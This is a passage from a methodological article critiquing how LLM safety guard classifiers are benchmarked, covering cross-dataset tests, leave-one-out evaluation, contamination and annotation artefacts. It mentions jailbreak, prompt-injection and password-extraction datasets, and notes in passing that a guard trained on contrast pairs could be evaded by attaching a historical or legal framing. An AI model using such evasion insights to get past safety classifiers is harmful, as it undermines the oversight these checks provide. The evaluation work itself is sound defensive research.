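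To find out why reasoning made so little difference, Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for the same input and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on 5% of inputs, and Na takes this as a sign that the guard reaches its verdict first and then writes reasoning to support it. That may be right, but 5% is large for this kind of comparison, since WildGuard's one-point lead over GPT-4 comes from less than 1% of the prompts.

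### The case for reasoning

Liu and colleagues did run an experiment with a fixed base model, and it seems to show a large benefit. These are their F1 scores for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Training data | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTrain, labels only | 62.96 | 72.05 | 87.96 | 74.32 |
| Four datasets, labels only | 70.74 | 77.99 | 68.10 | 72.28 |
| Four datasets, with reasoning | 78.57 | 78.46 | 85.99 | 81.01 |

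The paper gives the mean in the second row as 74.71, but the three scores average 72.28. Reasoning adds 6.3 points if we use the printed mean.

Most of the 6.3 points probably come from a weak label-only baseline. Its refusal score fell by 20 points when Liu and colleagues added three datasets, and by 31 in the 8B version, from 87.65 to 56.57. Adding data shouldn't lower a well-trained classifier's score that much. Na's label-only model, with the same base and nearly the same data, averages 81.42, well above either figure for this baseline.

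A better reply is that Na tested too little. One pass through the data, updating only a small set of added weights, may not be enough for a model to learn to reason well. GuardReasoner's second training stage added another point at 1B. Larger models may also benefit more, since GuardReasoner-8B averages 84.09, higher than LeanGuard. Na concludes that reasoning doesn't help at 3B either, but the paper has no label-only 3B model to compare with. The obvious next experiment is to train label-only models at 3B and 8B on this corpus.

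The strongest results in favour of reasoning come from ARBITER. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained it to write an argument that a prompt is safe, then an argument that it is unsafe, and then to weigh the two. The base model wrote its own training examples of this reasoning, so the gain can't come from a stronger model's knowledge. They also changed the training loss. The standard loss averages over every word the model writes, so when the explanation is long, the label has little effect on the loss even though it is the word that matters most. Their loss averages over the reasoning, the label and the other parts separately, then adds those averages with chosen weights.

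They trained on three datasets and tested each model on all three. The table gives the mean prompt F1 over the nine combinations, calculated from their results.

| | Standard loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 78.3 | not tried |
| One line of reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Both sides argued (ARBITER with the new loss) | 73.4 | 79.9 |

ARBITER beats the model without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations, by 1.5 points on average. But with the standard loss, reasoning lowers F1 in 17 of 18 comparisons, which agrees with Na's result and goes further. The benefit appears only with the new loss, and there is no result for the model without reasoning trained with that loss, so we can't tell whether reasoning causes the gain. The new loss might help that model too, because it lists the phrases that make a prompt unsafe as well as giving a label.

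These ablations also seem to use a single seed. In the combination with the largest gain, ARBITER scores 80.06, while its average over three seeds is 78.86.

LR-GUARD learned from ARBITER's reasoning but gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and it beat ARBITER in six of the nine combinations. So even if reasoning is useful during training, a guard may not need to write it out for every prompt it screens.

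## Testing on datasets the classifier was not trained on

A gain can be fairly measured and larger than chance, yet hold only for prompts made like the training data. Scoring the guard on datasets it was not trained on tests this directly. Islam and colleagues did so with LR-GUARD, the guard from October 2026 that reasons without writing out the steps. They trained a separate version on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The versions had the same base model and settings, and differed only in their training data and in the teacher, which had learned from the same dataset as its student.

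### What training on a benchmark's own data is worth

The table gives the mean F1 for prompt harm over three seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds. Scores on a guard's own test split are in bold.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **88.00** ± 0.55 | 82.91 ± 0.62 | 70.38 ± 0.53 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.28 ± 0.15 | **88.87** ± 0.19 | 69.25 ± 1.05 |
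| ToxicChat | 79.36 ± 0.51 | 73.80 ± 0.54 | **83.69** ± 0.42 |

In every column, the guard trained on that benchmark's own data scores highest. It leads the other two by 5.7 and 8.6 points on Aegis 2.0, by 6.0 and 15.1 on WildGuardMix, and by 13.3 and 14.4 on ToxicChat. The average lead is 10.5 points, far more than the one to three points by which many new guards beat the best existing one. A lead of a few points is therefore no evidence of a better method if the new guard trained on the benchmark's training split and the baseline didn't.

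Comparing F1 scores along a row is misleading because the datasets contain different shares of harmful prompts. This difference explains the whole drop for the guard trained on Aegis 2.0, which scores 88.0 on its own test split and 70.4 on ToxicChat. The published error rates imply that about 54% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts are harmful, against 7% for ToxicChat. On ToxicChat, the guard has a recall of 86% and an FPR of 4.4%. With those same rates, it would score about 91 if 54% of the prompts were harmful.

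Islam and colleagues also report recall and FPR for one seed, which show what kind of mistakes the guards make on unseen datasets. Each cell gives recall, then FPR, in percent.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **90.3 / 16.5** | 87.9 / 17.9 | 86.2 / 4.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 94.1 / 40.1 | **86.6 / 6.1** | 90.6 / 5.3 |
| ToxicChat | 72.2 / 12.4 | 62.6 / 6.6 | **85.4 / 1.4** |

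On a dataset they weren't trained on, the guards trained on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix catch slightly more harmful prompts than the guard trained on that dataset. Their F1 is lower because they raise far more false alarms. On ToxicChat, for example, the guard trained on WildGuardMix catches about 19 more of the 362 harmful prompts than the guard trained on ToxicChat, but raises about 187 more false alarms. Some of these may be prompts that the two datasets' safety policies treat differently. Raising the threshold for flagging a prompt might also remove many of them. A developer could check this by labelling a few hundred prompts from the new source and using them to reset the threshold.

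The guard trained on ToxicChat has about the same FPR on WildGuardMix as the guard trained on WildGuardMix, but its recall is 24 points lower. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because catching more harmful prompts would also mean more false alarms. The gap may come from the amount of training data as well as its source, since ToxicChat's training half has only about 5,000 prompts, roughly 360 of them harmful, while WildGuardTrain has tens of thousands of prompts.

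### A gain that disappears on other datasets

The same experiment shows how a method can improve on its own test split without improving elsewhere. This table gives LR-GUARD's F1 minus the F1 of its teacher, ARBITER, when both were trained on the same data.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **+0.77** | −1.32 | −1.43 |
| WildGuardMix | +0.43 | **−0.23** | +1.27 |
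| ToxicChat | +0.50 | +0.41 | **+1.39** |

LR-GUARD beats its teacher, ARBITER, by 0.77 points on Aegis 2.0 but trails it by 1.32 points on WildGuardMix and 1.43 on ToxicChat. A paper that trained and tested only on Aegis 2.0 would report only the gain. If ARBITER's scores vary between seeds about as much as LR-GUARD's, the 95% margins on these differences are about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.2 points, respectively. Seed variation alone could therefore explain the gain on Aegis 2.0 and, just barely, the loss on WildGuardMix, but probably not the loss on ToxicChat.

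Islam and colleagues conclude that LR-GUARD outperforms its teacher in most settings, both on its own test splits and on unseen datasets. LR-GUARD does score higher than its teacher on two of its three own test splits and four of the six unseen datasets, but the average difference is +0.64 points on the former and −0.02 on the latter. A better summary is that LR-GUARD matches its teacher on unseen data while running much faster, which is still useful.

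Testing classifiers only on the test split of their training dataset can also hide large differences between methods. The paper lists ToxicChat scores for four guards trained only on WildGuardMix: LR-GUARD, ARBITER and two sizes of LEG, an earlier lightweight guard. Their scores range from 86.9 to 89.1 on WildGuardTest, the WildGuardMix test set, but from 55.3 to 69.3 on ToxicChat.

Comparisons with guards trained on several sources also need care. GuardReasoner was trained on data from all three sources, so Islam and colleagues rightly treat all its scores as own-data scores. GuardReasoner-8B averages 82.3 on the three test sets. LR-GUARD averages 86.9 if each test set gets the version trained on it, but that figure combines three different guards, none of which averages more than 80.4 on its own. Most deployers would be better served by a guard that does reasonably well on all three test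 sets, though a deployer whose traffic closely resembles one benchmark might want the version trained on it.

### WildGuard without parts of its training data

The comparison of LR-GUARD's versions replaces the whole training set, whereas Rao and colleagues removed one part of WildGuard's training data at a time and retrained the guard. The table gives the guard's F1 for prompt harm on WildGuardTest and its mean F1 on five public benchmarks: ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench.

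| Training data | WildGuardTest | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Without synthetic direct prompts | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| Without synthetic adversarial prompts | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Without real chats | 88.7 | 83.9 |
| Without older annotator-written prompts | 86.8 | 84.8 |

Removing the synthetic direct prompts gives the best score on WildGuardTest and the worst on the public benchmarks. The 0.9-point rise on WildGuardTest could easily be due to chance, especially since the paper reports only one figure for each version. But a developer who looked only at WildGuardTest would conclude that these prompts, which make up over a third of the training data, don't help, and would probably release a worse classifier.

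Removing the real chats, which make up about 2% of the training items, changes the WildGuardTest score by only 0.2 points. On ToxicChat, which also consists of real prompts, F1 falls by 10.3 points, from 70.8 to 60.5. WildGuardTest couldn't have shown this drop because it contains no real chats. ToxicChat also accounts for nearly all of the drop in the public average, since the losses on the five benchmarks add up to about 11 points.

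Testing on a classifier's own test split can also understate a gain. Rao and colleagues compared the full guard, which is trained on prompt harm, response harm and refusal together, with separate guards for each task. Training on the tasks together raised F1 for response harm by only 0.6 points on WildGuardTest, but by 6.0 points on the public benchmarks.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Guards often train on a mixture of datasets, so the practical question is how well one will do on the next source of prompts, which isn't in the mixture. Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates this by treating each dataset in turn as the new source:

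1. Collect several labelled datasets and convert their labels to the same scheme, such as harmful and safe.
2. Set one dataset aside completely. Train on all the others, and use only those others to choose the threshold and other settings.
3. Score the classifier on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been set aside once.
5. Report the result for each dataset, as well as any average.

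The usual alternative, five-fold cross-validation, shuffles the items from all the datasets together and divides them into five parts. Each part serves once as the test set while the classifier trains on the other four. The classifier is therefore tested on new items from datasets it has already seen in training. The gap between this result and the result on datasets left out of training is an estimate of how much the classifier depends on having seen other items from the same dataset.

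*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures this gap for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Two password-extraction datasets use the same set-up, so Fomin merges the smaller one (114 samples) into the other, leaving 17 datasets to hold out. Each classifier is a linear probe, which takes the numbers an LLM computes internally as it processes a prompt, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up.

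| LLM that the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9, so one of the figures is probably slightly off.) All four probes have almost perfect and almost identical scores in cross-validation, but their scores are lower and differ more when datasets are held out.

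AUC measures how often a classifier scores the malicious item higher in a pair of one malicious and one benign item. Random guessing gets 0.5. The probe misorders about one pair in 250 at an AUC of 0.996, and about one in 11 at 0.912.

AUC covers all thresholds and doesn't depend on the base rate, so a drop of 8.4 points in AUC doesn't mean an equal drop in F1. The results by dataset allow F1 to be calculated for part of the benchmark, the 11 held-out datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely benign. On these, the Llama probe has a recall of about 75% and an FPR of about 7% at the default threshold. This gives an F1 of 0.80, which looks considerably worse than the AUC of 0.912.

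### How much the gap varies

Six of the datasets come with an official test split, so Fomin could compare accuracy on that split with accuracy when the whole dataset was held out. These are the results for the Llama probe:

| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset held out | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks and benign prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
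| Qualifire (jailbreaks and benign prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (ordinary business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (prompt injections and benign prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (prompt injections and benign prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different samples, and Deepset's test split has only 116 items, so small gaps between them could be due to chance. But gaps of 17 to 25 points on thousands of items are not. Half of the Jayavibhav items are malicious, so always giving the same answer would yield 50% accuracy. The probe's 69.1% is closer to that than to its score on the official split.

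An average over datasets is therefore a weak predictor of results on any particular new source. Results on a given dataset also depend on the LLM. On InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the held-out probe detects 98.9% of attacks when used with Llama-3.1-8B and none when used with Qwen-3.5-2B.

How hard the test is depends on what remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, so when one is held out, the other is still there to learn from. When Fomin held out both together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Holding out one dataset is too easy a test if the mixture contains a close relative of it, and a developer who expects entirely new kinds of harm should hold out whole groups. (It doesn't always make the test harder. On LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when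 the other hidden-instruction datasets were removed as well.)

The same idea applies within a single dataset. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated safety data in 13 language settings from rules found in AI regulations. They left 10% of the rules out of the first stage of training for their guard, BabelGuard-7B. On the simplest queries about those rules, the guard's F1 was 0.83, even with the rule included in its instructions. After a second stage of training that added the missing rules, F1 rose to 0.97. The generator, templates and labelling method were the same throughout, so most of the 14-point gain probably comes from training on examples of the rule itself.

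### How far Fomin's result applies to guard models

There are several reasons not to read the 8-to-16-point gap as the amount by which guard papers overstate their results.

- **The classifiers are linear probes.** Most guards are LLMs whose own weights are further trained, and these may carry over to new sources better or worse.
- **The task is broader.** "Malicious" covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that hijack an AI agent) and attempts to extract a password. Holding out Mosscap partly tests whether a classifier recognises a kind of attack it has rarely seen, not just a new source of familiar ones.
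- **Many of the datasets have only one label.** Six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. In cross-validation, a probe that recognises an Enron email never needs to judge whether it is malicious, and Fomin finds signs that the probes do partly recognise where prompts come from. WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat all contain both labels, so this shortcut is less useful there.
- **The AUC pools scores from different probes.** Each held-out dataset has its own probe, and Fomin notes that the best threshold varies widely between them. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUC drops even if each probe ranks its own items well.

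Fomin answers the objection about single-label datasets by looking at five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels. The gap on these five is 12.5 points, apparently in accuracy, so single-label test sets can't fully explain it. But the training mixture still contained the single-label datasets, and a cleaner test would remove them from training as well.

The LR-GUARD paper is a single-author workshop paper, but its main result fits the other evidence. LR-GUARD is a fine-tuned guard, and all three of its datasets contain both labels. Its F1 on a benchmark is still 6 to 15 points lower when it is trained on a different benchmark than when it is trained on the same one. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but I would be surprised to see a guard with no gap.

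Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving each dataset equal weight or penalising the classifier for recognising the source. They changed the results on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so the gap remains hard to close.

The main practical obstacle is compute. With 17 datasets, the procedure needs 17 training runs. Each run takes minutes for a linear probe but could require a great deal of compute for an 8-billion-parameter guard. A reasonable compromise is to hold out three or four datasets that differ as much as possible in who wrote the prompts and how.

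### Whether an unseen dataset is really unseen

A benchmark that looks unseen may not be, because datasets share sources. WildGuard's older annotator-written prompts include some from the Aegis training set, and removing all the annotator-written prompts lowers the guard's score on Aegis by 10 points. The average over the five public benchmarks falls by only 1.3 points. That is nearly 7 points in total, so the scores on the other four must rise by about 3 points combined. The older data's apparent general benefit therefore comes from training on one benchmark's own source.

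BabelGuard shows the same effect. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of the 7B guard on their own data only, and another on that data plus 25,000 items from each of two other benchmarks' training sets, PolyGuardMix and Nemotron. The extra data raised average F1 on existing benchmarks from 0.79 to 0.82. Nearly all of that gain came from Nemotron's two tests, where F1 rose from 0.87 to 0.92 for prompts and from 0.80 to 0.92 for responses. The best competing guard averages 0.77, so BabelGuard leads by 5 points with the extra data and 2 points without it.

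Two datasets can also be related without sharing any prompts. Islam and colleagues take the LR-GUARD trained on WildGuardMix and test it on WildJailbreak and XSTest, calling both benchmarks out-of-domain. But WildJailbreak comes from the same project as WildTeaming, the method that produced WildGuardTrain's adversarial prompts. GPT-4 also wrote many of WildGuardTrain's harmless prompts to match XSTest's ten categories of safe questions that sound dangerous. Neither test is therefore evidence of how the guard handles an unfamiliar style of prompt.

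LR-GUARD gets an F1 of 97.9 on WildJailbreak, but about 90% of the test prompts are harmful, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 95.0. LR-GUARD's false positive rate of 9% is more informative, although it is based on only about 210 harmless prompts.

The base model's pretraining data is another source of overlap. *Gate AI* (2026) points out that public prompt-injection datasets, including Deepset, SafeGuard and BIPIA, are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern LLM. All three are among Fomin's 18. Seeing a prompt in pretraining helps a detector less than training on it with its label, unless the label was on the same web page. Nobody has measured how much this overlap affects guards' results. Fomin's results show no obvious pattern. Deepset and SafeGuard have the smallest gaps in the table above, but the held-out probe classifies only 63%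 of BIPIA items correctly, even though 95% of them are malicious.

### Checking for overlap

Zhao and colleagues show how to check for shared items, although they compared the training and test splits of a single dataset. They found no identical texts, even after removing differences in spacing, capitalization and character encoding. They then used an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as nearby vectors, to match each test query with the most similar training query about the same rule. They read all 14 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.70 and found no near-duplicates.

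This procedure would work just as well between datasets, with two changes. The search should cover the whole training set, because different datasets don't share rules. The reviewers should also read a sample of pairs below the threshold, since a prompt and its jailbreak rewrite or translation might have a lower similarity score than two unrelated prompts on the same topic. A clean result only rules out copies, so the datasets could still share generators, labellers or templates.

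Fomin found that 10.5% of items in the benchmark were exact duplicates of items in another of its datasets. All were benign items shared by the benign-only datasets. Holding out one dataset leaves the copies from the others in the training data, so the paper is wrong to claim that this eliminates the leakage. Fomin is probably right that removing duplicates would widen the gap, since the held-out results benefit from those copies.

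### Writing new test prompts

Another way to get unseen data is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on 1,300 public prompts and only 33.8% accurate on 145 newly written ones, and suggests overfitting or contaminated training data as the reason. But the new prompts hide harmful requests in professional contexts, while most of the public ones are blunt, so the drop could come entirely from the new prompts being harder. Separating the two explanations would require new blunt prompts as well.

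A new dataset can also test a different task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts from JBB-Behaviors. The detector probably scored zero because it was built to find prompt injections, and JBB-Behaviors contains only plain requests, harmful and harmless. In Fomin's tests, what appears to be the same detector caught 100% of password-extraction attempts and 74% of jailbreaks, but 0% of plain harmful requests. *GuardNet* instead calls the drop in F1 evidence of memorisation.

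### What wide benchmark suites add

Most guard papers test on between three and ten datasets. GuardBench, from 2024, combines 40. They include more than 30,000 English prompts, versions of those prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish, and a separate set of responses. With this many datasets, one unusual dataset has less effect on the ranking, and the tests cover conditions that a developer might not think to include. For example, the guard MD-Judge has an F1 of 86 on GuardBench's English prompts, but between 66 and 72 in the other four languages.

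The number of independent sources matters more than the number of items when judging whether a gain carries over to new datasets. Harsh and colleagues compared guards on 79,331 samples, but these come from only four datasets. With that many samples, the margin of error for those four is very small, but we still learn little about how the guards would perform on a fifth.

If a new guard were no better than the old one, it would have about an even chance of beating it on each unseen dataset. It would win on three out of three datasets one time in eight, so that result is weak evidence of improvement. It would win on at least nine out of ten only about 1% of the time. These figures assume that the datasets are unrelated, so two derived from the same source should count as one.

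A benchmark that combines many datasets may still include some that the classifier was trained on. Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat supply 65% of the items in GuardZoo, the benchmark by Mo and colleagues, so for a classifier trained on all three, most of the benchmark would come from datasets it was trained on. GuardZoo relabels every item under one list of 15 categories, which reduces the differences between the original datasets' policies. GuardBench keeps more of its source datasets' problems, and Kang and colleagues criticise it for this and for lacking detailed categories by domain.

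A suite's results by dataset are more useful than its average, because a reader can remove every dataset that shares a source, generator or labelling method with the classifier's training data and recalculate the gain on the rest. If only two or three datasets remain, the gain has been tested on only that many independent datasets, however many the suite contains.

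## Looking for annotation artefacts behind a gain

A guard that does worse on unseen datasets may have learned something that is true of its training data but not of harmful prompts in general. An annotation artefact is a regularity of this kind: it comes from the way people collected or labelled the data, and it predicts the label without being what makes an item harmful. If the test set has the same artefact, a guard that uses it gets a higher F1. (A guard can also score higher by reproducing the annotators' mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

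### The classic case

The best-known artefacts come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the second sentence alone. It did well, although a person who hadn't seen the first sentence could do little better than guess. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) list similar results for reading comprehension and argument reasoning, and trace many of them to the design of the task and to vague instructions for the people writing and labelling the items.

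The cues were simple. People who have to write a contradiction often negate something. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report that in MNLI, a standard inference dataset, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. Two sentences that share many words usually have the label "implies". BERT, an older language model, gets well over 80% on MNLI after ordinary training, but only about 52% on HANS, a test set where shared words are often misleading and guessing gets 50%.

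### How artefacts get into safety data

The simplest artefact arises when one source supplies only one label. WildGuardTrain includes 6,000 harmless prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A guard can label all of them correctly from their style alone.

Generated data can have the same problem if the instructions to the generator differ by label. Rao and colleagues told GPT-4 to make harmful prompts as specific as possible. For many of the harmless ones, they asked for requests that only seem dangerous, and gave a one-line question about tennis as an example. All eight harmless prompts they print as examples are short questions. If harmful prompts are more often commands, a question mark is evidence that a prompt is harmless.

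The responses carry a similar risk. The researchers added the sentence "This request is nuanced and potentially harmful, so please refuse" to get refusals. LLMs tend to echo their instructions, so the refusals may contain words that an ordinary chatbot would use less often. WildGuardTest came from the same process, so a guard that learned to recognise this wording would score higher on it.

Trigger words are another source of artefacts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team told an LLM to include words such as "bomb", "TNT" and "black powder" to get varied prompts about explosives. This makes the words more common in harmful prompts unless other data balance them. The problem was worse in an earlier toxicity dataset, cited by Paullada and colleagues, in which words for queer identities were disproportionately common in texts labelled toxic.

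Refusal phrases can also predict labels. Ravuru and Srivastava searched the safety part of RewardBench2, a dataset of preferred and rejected responses, for surface patterns that predict the label. Apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and every response that matched the pattern had the same label. This association may be partly legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. But a model trained on such data could learn to reward the apology itself.

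### The Chinese sentence about the weather

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes how a change to the training data created an artefact. An early version of the guard missed many harmful prompts in languages other than English, so the developers translated the harmful half of the training data and left the harmless half in English. The guard then learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

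The remedy was to translate each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart. The developers say that this only partly worked, and that every group of languages still has a far higher FPR than English. But they compare the other languages with an English FPR of 4.3%, which comes from different benchmarks. Their results table has an English figure from the same multilingual test, and it is 22.1%. These are the figures for the 0.8B model:

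| Languages | Harmful share of training data | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% |

Results for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Arabic-script languages are about as good as for English, so the original artefact seems to be gone there. Results in the last two rows are still very poor. Those rows probably cover only Thai and Hindi, because the table's overall averages match a plain mean over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a translated benchmark with no other languages from those two groups.

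The developers attribute the high FPRs to these two groups having the smallest share of harmful training data, but in their own figures three other groups have smaller shares and much lower FPRs. The cause is unknown. A simple check would be to run a few hundred ordinary Thai and Hindi sentences through the guard. If it flags everyday remarks, such as comments about the weather, the script or language is still acting as a cue. If it flags only harmless questions about sensitive subjects, the problem is probably where it sets the boundary between harmful and harmless text in those languages.

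### Trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a classifier too simple to understand a request, so any F1 it reaches can be achieved without understanding. Rao and colleagues included one for refusals, a list of phrases such as "I cannot assist" and "As an AI language model". The table shows F1 for refusal detection on WildGuardTest. The first row is calculated from the number of refusals.

| Method | F1 |
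|---|---|
| Flag everything | 50.3 |
| List of phrases | 66.3 |
| LibrAI-LongFormer-ref | 70.1 |
| WildGuard | 88.6 |
| GPT-4 | 92.4 |

WildGuard's advertised 26.4% gain is measured against LibrAI-LongFormer-ref, a trained refusal detector that scores less than four F1 points higher than a list of stock phrases. WildGuard scores 22 points higher than the list, so these phrases can't explain most of its score.

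But the researchers wrote the list by hand after looking at refusals, and it contains oddities such as "September 2021", presumably from chatbots stating when their training data end. A classifier that learns its own cues from the training set is a tougher test. Three are worth running, and each takes minutes on a laptop:

- **Word counts.** Train a logistic regression on how often each word occurs, ignoring word order.
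- **Length and format.** Use only features such as the number of words, question marks, line breaks and non-Latin characters.
- **Partial input.** Hide the part of the item that should decide the label, and train on the rest.

A good score on a partial-input test is suspicious only if the task requires the missing information. LibrAI-LongFormer-harm classifies response harm from the response alone, without the prompt, and its F1 of 63.2 on WildGuardTest is higher than the first Llama Guard's 50.5. That is no sign of an artefact, since instructions for making a weapon, for example, are harmful whatever the prompt was.

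The reverse test, which hides the response, is more revealing. Suppose a classifier labels every prompt correctly and gives each response the same label as its prompt. If all 299 harmful responses follow harmful prompts, its F1 is 54 to 57, depending on which count of harmful prompts is right, compared with 29 for flagging every response. A guard with an F1 of 55 for response harm may therefore be using little more than the prompt.

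For prompt harm, there is no second text to hide, so a reasonable substitute is to keep only the prompt's first three words, or only its punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". A person couldn't judge harm from these, so any F1 well above that of flagging every prompt needs an explanation.

If a word-count model comes within a few points of a new guard, the benchmark can't show that the guard does much more than count words, though other data might. One option is to drop the items that the simple model gets right with high confidence and compare the old and new guards on the rest. Paullada and colleagues describe an algorithm, AFLITE, that automates this filtering. The remaining items are harder by design and probably mislabelled more often, so the difference between the guards' scores is informative, but a low score by itself means little.

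### Predicting the source dataset

Another check is to try to predict which dataset an item came from using the classifier's internal features. Fomin did this for the 18-dataset benchmark of malicious and benign prompts, using features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts an LLM's internal numbers into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Each feature is meant to stand for a single recognisable concept. A logistic regression on these features identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 86% to 89% on the raw internal numbers.

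Fomin gives 5.6%, or one in 18, as the baseline. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. The 96.6% result is far above both. This isn't surprising, because every item in Mosscap starts with the same instructions about guarding a password, and the LLMail items are all laid out as emails.

How well an item's source dataset predicts its label matters more. Based on the published dataset sizes and label shares, a classifier that recognised each item's dataset and answered with that dataset's more common label would be right on about 90% of the benchmark, with an F1 of 0.88. It would do this without considering whether a prompt is malicious. On datasets held out of training, it would have no basis for choosing a label.

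The same calculation for WildGuardTrain, treating each part of the training set as a source, gives an accuracy of 62% to 64%, compared with 53% for always answering "harmful". Recognising the source is much less useful there, mainly because the large synthetic part with jailbreaks is evenly split between harmful and harmless prompts. Anyone combining datasets can do this calculation before training. A high result shows that recognising the source would help the guard, but not that the guard does so.

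### Which features depend on one dataset

Fomin also looked for individual features that a classifier uses only because of one dataset. The method compares a feature's weight in the linear probe after training on everything with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data and falls to 0.5 without one dataset, its retention is at most 0.25. Negative retention means the feature switches from evidence of malice to evidence of safety, or the reverse. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

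Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 for Gemma-3-27B (44%). The percentage depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. It also rises with the number of features examined, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. I would not quote any of these figures as the share of a classifier made up of shortcuts.

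Fomin counts eight of the 14 shortcuts as barely more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones, which makes them easy to catch in other ways. The other six are much more common in malicious prompts and look like good evidence, but they lose most of their weight when one dataset is left out. One of them keeps only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset.

A bigger problem is that the measure can't distinguish an artefact from a real kind of harm that only one dataset covers. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcut features, more than any other dataset, and contains nearly all the attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly detects such attempts would lose its weight without Mosscap, because it wouldn't help classify the rest of the training data. So low retention is a reason to check whether a feature is an artefact by reading the texts that activate it.

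### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair tests a suspected cue by putting it in both a harmful and a harmless prompt, so it can test only what the two prompts share. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the example of "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This pair trains a guard not to treat "make" as a sign of harm, but a guard was unlikely to do that anyway. The pair also makes "bomb" more predictive of harm, because the word appears only in the harmful prompt. The method of asking for harmful prompts that contain "bomb" has the same effect.

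A guard that flags every mention of a bomb gets this pair right, but it would also flag a student asking who planned the bombing of Dresden. XSTest-style prompts are better at exposing this because they keep the alarming word in the harmless prompt, as in a question about how to "fire away" in a debate. Many of them change the subject completely, though, so a guard can get them right by recognising an idiom.

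The pairs in *HaloGuard 1.0* are stricter, because the harmless prompt also stays on the harmful one's topic. The harmless prompt approaches that topic from one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics. For arson, both prompts might mention accelerants and ignition points, but the harmless one would come from someone investigating a fire.

Scoring by pair makes the result easier to interpret. A guard that relies only on what the two prompts have in common gives both the same verdict, so it gets one right in each pair. If it flags both every time, its F1 is 0.67 even though it gets no pairs fully right. A guard with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 20% would get about 72% of pairs fully right if its mistakes were independent.

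Contrast pairs can also introduce artefacts. If the harmless prompt always refers to a statute or a historical event, a guard may learn that such references make a prompt safe, and an attacker could get past it by adding one. The HaloGuard developers seem aware of this, since they reject "harmless" prompts that merely wrap a harmful request in fiction or history, and apply the same jailbreak framings to both sides of a pair. Paullada and colleagues mention that VQA-CP, an image-question dataset rearranged to remove such cues, turned out to have new ones. The word-count model is therefore worth running on the pairs too, and it should do no better than chance.

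### Does the cue cause the score?

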